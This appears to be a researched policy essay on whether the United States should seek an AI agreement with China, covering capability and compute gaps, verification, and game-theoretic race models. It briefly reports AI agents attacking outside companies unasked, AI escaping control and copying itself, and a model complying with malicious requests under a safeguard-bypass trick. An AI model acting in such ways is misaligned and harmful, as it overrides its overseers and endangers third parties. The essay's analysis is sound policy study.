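# International agreement on advanced AI as a goal for the leading AI power

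## What an agreement on advanced AI would cover, and who leads

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a set of promises between governments about how they and the companies under their jurisdiction build, test and use the most capable AI systems. No treaty in force limits how capable those systems may become. The United States and China matter most to any such limit. The United States is currently the leading power, the state whose developers have the most capable AI, and China is the follower, the state closest behind.

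People who want an agreement fear a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can correct or stop them. They also fear misuse, since a small group with a capable model might design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and war, since a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI may strike first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds mass unemployment. He also notes that governments may agree on a limit for different reasons and would then struggle to agree on when to lift it.

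### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and look for flaws in a bank's computers. A chess program is not frontier AI, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, applies the term to today's most advanced models, so a system that qualified two years ago may not qualify now.

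To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, feeds it text, images and code, and changes the weights little by little until the output improves. The weights then stay fixed while the model answers questions or carries out tasks, which engineers call inference. Some developers release "open-weight" models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run the model.

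Training and running an AI model both take compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (21 trillion trillion) to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023.

Treaty designers start from chips because chips are physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for focusing on them. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, which have doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A government can withhold chips from a rival, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Engineers can measure how much computation a chip does per second, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI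 chips, so a control system would need only a few firms to agree. However, a count of chips shows only how much training a country could do, not what it trained or how well.

### How far ahead the United States is

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as the 144.9 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was released seven and a half months earlier, in mid-April.

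Finke's July 2026 paper also puts the lead at about seven months, but he takes that figure from Epoch as an assumption, and the model data behind it end in December 2025. Newer estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, tested a later Chinese model in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies only to hacking skill and puts GLM-5.3, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI reported a shorter lag for early 2026, four months on average, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late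 November of a gap of up to nine months.

A lead of six to nine months is a fair estimate from this evidence, and nobody outside the companies can make a much better one. CAISI compared publicly released models, so its comparison leaves out any model that a company shares only with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview in April 2026. Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models to themselves.

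The same gap can look trivial or huge in other units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that a leading Chinese model scored 32.2 percent on a government test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Even a gap of a few percent can represent months of work. The four-month lag between open and closed models came to eight points on Epoch's index, or roughly 5 percent of a frontier score. Months are more useful to a negotiator because they measure how soon the follower will be able to do what the leader does today.

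The United States is much further ahead in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site's computers can draw, and Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer which chips it uses. To compare different chips, they converted them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, and Nvidia's newer B200 to about 2.5. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity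 of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The gap between the two countries is somewhat smaller than the gap between the two sites. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This ratio probably overstates the difference in what developers can use, since a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country. Domestic production suggests a larger gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. China is closer in data center capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts in the United States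 and more than 24 in China, though their figures cover all kinds of data centers.

### Why the two gaps differ

The two gaps differ partly because one is measured as a delay and the other as a ratio, which sounds worse when the quantity is growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If both countries' compute grew at that pace, a country with a seventh of the compute would be a little over two years behind, which is still much longer than seven months.

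The rest concerns how Chinese developers make up for missing chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, credits their talent, their skill in getting around American export controls on chips, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in the second and third explanations. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar division in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They argue that Chinese capability is partly homegrown and partly derived from the United States, and they count smuggled chips, espionage and distillation in the derived part. They think the better question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If the derived part is large, Chinese companies would slow down too.

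Compute also matters beyond the quality of a country's best models. A country needs it to serve customers, conduct experiments and run many copies of a model at once. With equally good models, a state with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this point when it forecast that Chinese models would catch up during 2025. They did not, but model quality and total capacity are still distinct, and an agreement that limited only one would leave the leader with its advantage in the other.

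### From an alert line to a ban

The least demanding agreement would set up an alert line that one government could use to warn another of an AI accident or ask whether an attack came from the other's territory. Washington and Moscow have had a line for military emergencies since 1963. An alert line would not restrict either side or require it to reveal how its systems work.

A further step is shared testing, in which governments examine models together, or by the same methods, and exchange the results. Britain and the United States did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, the Chinese model in Shen's report. In one part of the test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave the model a software flaw and measured whether it could build a complete attack from it. The two allies needed no permission to test their rival's model because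 its weights are open. Testing alongside China would mean giving it some access to unreleased models.

Governments could also require developers to give notice of very large training runs. In a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, a developer would notify its government or an international body before the run, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before switching on the machines. Smaller runs would be exempt.

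A compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the FLOP used to train a model, is the first of these measures to forbid anything. Finke stresses that models would keep improving even under a cap below today's usual level, because developers would find better data and better algorithms. Epoch's figures support this. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and scored 136.5 on the capabilities index, where the original GPT-4 scored 125.8. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed a training run six times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. To keep capability from rising, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap or limit research as well.

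A pause is an agreed halt to work that makes frontier AI more capable, by whatever route. It would therefore cover laboratory work and small experiments, where inspectors have much less to count. A ban would permanently rule out some kinds of AI, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Finke cites a 2023 proposal by Anthony Aguirre never to develop certain levels of capability, but notes that most plans would eventually lift the limits, since permanent limits would also give up the benefits.

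### Binding promises and checkable promises

Governments can put any of these measures into a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty binds states in international law, and an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one. It can also be hard to leave because, as Finke points out, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal from a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A political commitment is a promise without legal force, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of frontier AI. Leaders can make one in weeks, and their successors can drop it as quickly. The practical difference between the two may be smaller than the legal one. Finke expects that great powers would comply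 with even a treaty mainly to protect their reputations, as long as no party has the technical means to halt another's AI work.

A binding promise may still be impossible to check. Transparency is a state or company disclosing information about its AI work, and verification is another party checking whether the disclosure is true. For example, a company might publish the FLOP total of its latest training run, and inspectors could verify it by comparing it with the data center's power records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on developers' own reports, which it says cannot replace outside checks. It judges that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training, but cannot yet reliably verify what goes on inside a model.

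When a state cannot check what its rival is doing, it tends to prepare for the worst, and the rival sees those preparations and does the same. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, even if neither wants a fight. AI worsens this dilemma because the same model can be used for defense and attack. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst saw the model as a weapon, writing that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, to protect against authoritarian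 power and to be in a better position to discuss safety with China. A planner in Beijing would see the same lead as one or two years of vulnerability, and a reason to build chips faster.

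## Deciding whether the leading power gains from coordination

A leading power that accepts limits on frontier AI gives up some of its advantage, so an adviser has to ask what the power gets in return. The usual alternative is to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that a state races when its AI policy aims mainly at building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence might follow soon after it. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's.

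### What the leader stands to gain

A serious AI accident in China would harm Americans too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites genetic evidence that the virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic, which spread across borders, probably came from a research laboratory. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself over the internet. A longer American lead would not prevent such an accident, and Chinese developers may test less if they are hurrying to catch up. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US testing office CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic cites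 these figures as a reason to stay ahead, but they are also a reason to want Chinese developers to be more careful, which Washington would have to negotiate because it cannot order it.

Racing also reduces the leader's own margin for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race leaves less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, draws staff and money away from that work, and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Anthropic wants the United States to win but concedes much of this if the race is close. It expects companies to release models without prudent testing, and governments to avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind.

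Some people conclude that the leader should build a larger lead, then use part of it to slow down and work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in an influential 2024 essay. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the US government would want to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

The leading power can also shape rules more easily. Anthropic expects the political system that builds the most advanced AI to set the norms for everyone else. A leader also has more to trade. *The IAEA Solution*, a formal study of technology races named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each side would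 lose more than it gained by breaking it. When being first is very valuable, though, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the two.

### The Manhattan Trap

A race may also provoke the follower to steal the leader's technology or attack its laboratories. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) build their case for coordination around this danger. The title refers to the wartime atomic bomb project, which a congressional advisory commission proposed in 2024 as a model for an American push to AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who favor such a project and argue that these premises make it reckless.

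They grant two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and the new system would have to neutralize a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

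A nuclear-armed follower that sees the leader getting close expects to lose its deterrent for good, so it has a reason to act before the project is finished. It might hack the leader's data centers or bomb its chip plants, hoping to keep the war limited. It might instead steal the model's weights, much as Soviet spies took key information from the Manhattan Project. According to Katzke and Futerman, the leader gains no lasting lead unless it can prevent such theft, but preventing it gives the follower more reason to attack.

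Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the follower might hold off, and reject each. The follower might not understand what is coming, but then it is not racing, and the leader does not need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but satellites can detect the construction, and the project would also leave traces in power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Finally, the follower might think it can win, but then the race would be very close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

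If the leader gets through all this without a war, it still has to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is to fail, but they point out that a system able to defeat every army is the worst possible one to lose control of, and that a sudden jump in capability leaves the least time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled system would be dangerous at home, and a race meant to protect democracy might end it in the United States. Whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as over foreign armies, and a fast, secret project would have escaped public oversight from the start.

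Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does and races only because it expects the other to. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A state in a trust dilemma gains nothing by cheating on a partner that complies, so inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice for any state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back.

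The argument depends heavily on the numbers chosen, however. Supporters of racing would reject the assumption that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational government builds superintelligence. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will choose to build superintelligence.

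The danger of attack is also less certain than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over research that looks harmless. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the program. A visible surge in a rival's AI could change leaders' minds, as could a crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is produced. Rendall and colleagues also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a follower has less reason to attack, but the leader also has less reason to race. That supports the link *The Manhattan Trap* draws between the two incentives, but it lowers the stakes.

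The conclusion also applies only to the few enormous projects that might produce superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect limits on these projects to work better than arms control for AI in general, which they think would probably fail because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. An official who only wants American companies to stay ahead in ordinary AI could therefore accept their whole argument without doing anything differently.

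### The case for winning first, and the replies

People who want the United States to race often cite the nature of the Chinese state. Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on people to watch and punish their subjects, and that powerful AI could remove this dependence. China has already used facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data to control minorities in Xinjiang. AI could also change the military balance quickly, since a government can put a new hacking or targeting capability to use in weeks. On this view, keeping such a government from leading in AI justifies a somewhat higher risk of an accident.

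Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance as long as America stays a liberal democracy, but they argue that a race makes it less likely to stay one. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race. Holding back also need not mean giving up the lead, because the United States would still be ahead if both countries stopped at today's level.

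It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little sign in China's public behavior of a sprint to superintelligence. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, which a government in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But in 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba's plan is not the Chinese government's, though the government's public behavior is weak evidence of what it does in secret. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

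Another objection is that limits would delay enormous benefits. Aligned AGI could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and counteract aging, so each year of delay would mean more deaths. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute warned that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but do not share, a subtler objection that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need highly capable models to study and may soon need them as assistants.

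Delaying a technology only postpones its benefits, while extinction is permanent. Some of the delay would happen anyway because, as skeptics of very fast growth point out, new ideas have to go through procurement and production before they help anyone. Pethokoukis's warning about China applies to a country that stops alone, and is much weaker if both countries stop. The point about safety research is harder to answer, because a race gives researchers better models to study but less time with each one, and nobody has measured which matters more. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the two countries could work together on safety research even if they agree on nothing else, which would avoid the trade-off. A long pause would still do real harm, including to sick people who would wait longer for new treatments.

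The hardest objection for any negotiator to answer is that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They add that China, being behind, gains from any rule that slows everyone who obeys it. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector's inventory would look the same either way. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and to deny China chips and tools without seeking China's consent.

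Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, replies in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that inspectors could monitor the industry behind the models. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that make the most advanced chips, and on Nvidia for most of the designs. A large AI data center uses as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. An inspector checking the size of a training run does not need to know whether the model will be used to write legal briefs or phishing emails.

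Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same bottlenecks for their own policy. A supply chain narrow enough to keep chips out of China is also narrow enough to help police an agreement. They also report that Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organizations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks weaken export controls as much as they would weaken a treaty. Miotti acknowledges that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

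The historical examples do little to settle the question. Dodge and Hochberg chose examples of treaties that the other side broke. Miotti answers that skeptics once doubted nuclear nonproliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record may owe more to fear of retaliation than to any treaty.

Finally, a global regime might strengthen authoritarian governments. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing would use it to write the rules, slow the United States, and spread American technology to China and its friends. They compare it with Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programs. An agency strong enough to stop superintelligence everywhere would also give great power to any government that gained control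 of it.

These are good reasons to avoid certain designs, but two governments can agree on a cap without creating an agency or handing over technology. The comparison with Atoms for Peace is a stronger objection to bargains like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader shares discoveries in exchange for restraint. Racing also risks lasting tyranny, since, as Rendall and colleagues note, an American monopoly on superintelligence could serve a dictator at home.

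### Why racers cut corners

Formal models show how rivals who all fear a disaster might still bring one about. Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

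A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, which measures how much capability matters to winning. Each extra win is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all races when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more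 teams or more enmity, and rises with µ, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

The result depends on what the teams know about each other. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. When every team knows everything, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose two bitter rivals have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.2. To stay just ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

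The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In each row, the risk is lowest when no team knows its own position or anyone else's. Between the two rivals, it is highest when both know their own position and the other's. If this held in practice, diplomats who share information to reduce mistrust, as they usually do, could raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck.

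Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. In their version, two states compete, and a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead improves those odds. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. At 50, it wins more than 99 percent of the time, which is close to the original model. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then improves a state's odds by a lot.

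They also find that information can help. Two states that can see each other's progress may discover that they are far apart, in which case both relax, or nearly level, in which case both cut corners. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, because even level rivals then gain little by taking risks, and the alarm is stronger when a small lead decides everything. In one of their simulations, with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

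Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The boast was false, but the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviets had only four. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, illustrates the opposite effect, because it showed Washington that its rival was close and set off the space race. These cases show that both effects are plausible. They do not test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit it and because a missile buildup is a different danger from an accident with an untested technology.

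Two further results are relevant to the United States and China. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments can cause one as well, both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This second assumption describes AI better, because several companies in each country train powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do, a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than it would against another democracy.

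A wide lead does not always improve safety, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal study, finds that a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A highly hostile follower that is close behind may use it before catching up, because that is its best chance to get ahead. The leader may therefore improve safety more by reducing hostility than by adding a few months to its lead.

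### A worked example

A small example shows how the level of risk can change the whole problem. The leader and the follower each choose to race or to hold back. Winning is worth 1, shared control 0.5, losing 0 and catastrophe −1. If both hold back, they share control and there is no catastrophe. If one races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, the leader wins 80 percent of the time.

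Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent when both states race and 15 percent when only one does. A state that races alone gets 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 = 0.70, and the state that holds back gets 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. If both race, the leader gets 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.44, and the follower gets 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.04. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

| Lower risk | Follower holds back | Follower races |
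|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| Leader races | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.44, −0.04 |

The leader does better by racing whether the follower holds back (0.70 against 0.50) or races (0.44 against −0.15). So does the follower (0.70 against 0.50 if the leader holds back, and −0.04 against −0.15 if the leader races). Both therefore race, although both would be better off with shared control. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it because each side gains by breaking its word.

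Doubling the risks raises them to 40 percent when both powers race and 30 percent when only one does. A lone racer then gets 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and its rival gets −0.30. If both race, the leader gets 0.60 × 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.08, and the follower gets 0.60 × 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.28.

| Higher risk | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.30, 0.40 |
| Leader races | 0.40, −0.30 | 0.08, −0.28 |

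Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, since it yields 0.50 and racing yields 0.40. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. This is the trust dilemma described in *The Manhattan Trap*. It arises once the risk from a single racer passes 25 percent, where racing alone is worth the same as shared control. Much of the disagreement over policy therefore depends on how large that risk is. Two advisers who agree about everything else, including China's character, will recommend opposite policies if one puts the risk at 15 percent and the other at 30.

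The example also shows why the leader is harder to persuade. At the lower risk, an agreement that both sides keep improves the leader's position by only 0.06, from 0.44 to 0.50, while the follower gains 0.54. If the leader expected to win 90 percent of the time, the race would be worth 0.52 to it, and it would reject an equal split even if the follower were certain to comply. The leader also needs more trust in the other side. At the higher risk, it should hold back only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the follower will too, while the follower needs to be only 17 percent sure of the leader. The leader's threshold is far above the one in nine implied by Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, so how reliable verification must be depends heavily on what each side thinks it could win.

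The terms of the deal also matter, as a model by Roussel and colleagues shows. In it, a state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or develop AI slowly and carefully, which the paper calls a pause. A state that pauses can still win. When the winner takes everything and the two states are level, each does best to answer caution with caution if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time at equal speed, it prefers to match the follower's caution almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be, because it keeps its advantage when both slow down. The follower prefers to match the leader's caution only if a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as winning is good. A leader may therefore accept a mutual slowdown that keeps it ahead much more readily than equal control, while a follower may prefer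 equal control.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker result that rivals race however large the catastrophe might be. In its worked example, the follower is certain to race, and the leader's restraint would not lower the risk at all. The leader therefore faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it races. A government that believes it is in this position will decide based only on its chance of winning, however much it fears the catastrophe.

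Surveys of experts do not settle how large the risk is. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these, of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent. The researchers were giving opinions about AI in general, not comparing a race with an agreement. In the worked example, if a lone racer's risk is 5 or 15 percent, each side does better to race whatever the other does. That result assumes a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe counts as −5, holding back becomes the best response to the other side's restraint at a risk of just over 8 percent. At −9, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

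## Deciding when to negotiate, and how long a lead lasts

A leader that wants an agreement can offer terms now, widen its lead and negotiate later, or slow its own developers without waiting for others. The choice depends on how long the lead will last and on how soon AI takes over the work of improving AI, which could make progress much faster. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about this automation, *Pacing the Frontier*. They believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

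The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter in August and found the claim about automation better supported than the rest. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. METR, a research organization, estimates that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But Epoch AI's tests had not shown a recent speedup in general capability. IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and the word "pacing" too vague to act on. It proposes a conditional version, in which the government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage any developer that crossed one to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work.

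### Now, later or alone

The simplest argument for offering terms now is that a leader can use its lead as leverage only while it has one. Miotti warns that delay may also make an agreement harder to verify.

IFP wants the United States to start talking with China now but bargain later, from a stronger position. It recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to draft joint guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification tools each side would use. Meanwhile, the United States would extend its lead, which IFP puts at about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines would add several months, and stopping distillation about seven more, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. IFP expects this to give the US government more leverage and American companies more time for safety work.

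The parts add up to two years only if "several" means at least nine, and the distillation figure comes from an industry that wants protection from distillation. A longer lead also takes time to build. Even if Chinese developers stopped, the lead would grow by only one month per month, so going from eight months to 24 would take 16 months. If they instead took a month to make the progress that American developers had made in half a month, it would take 32 months, until the spring of 2029. OpenAI hopes to have a true automated researcher by March 2028. A government that waits for the longer lead may therefore start negotiating after the development it most wanted to control has happened.

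China may also react before the lead is complete. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. *The Manhattan Trap* centers on this danger, and the same doubts apply about whether leaders would start a war over research. Bauschard also asks what the lead is in, since a better test score matters militarily only if it gives one side an ability the other cannot counter, and China might still be ahead in factories, energy or robots.

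In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei saw the plan as urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, without being asked to. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

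Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, June 2026). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026). He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

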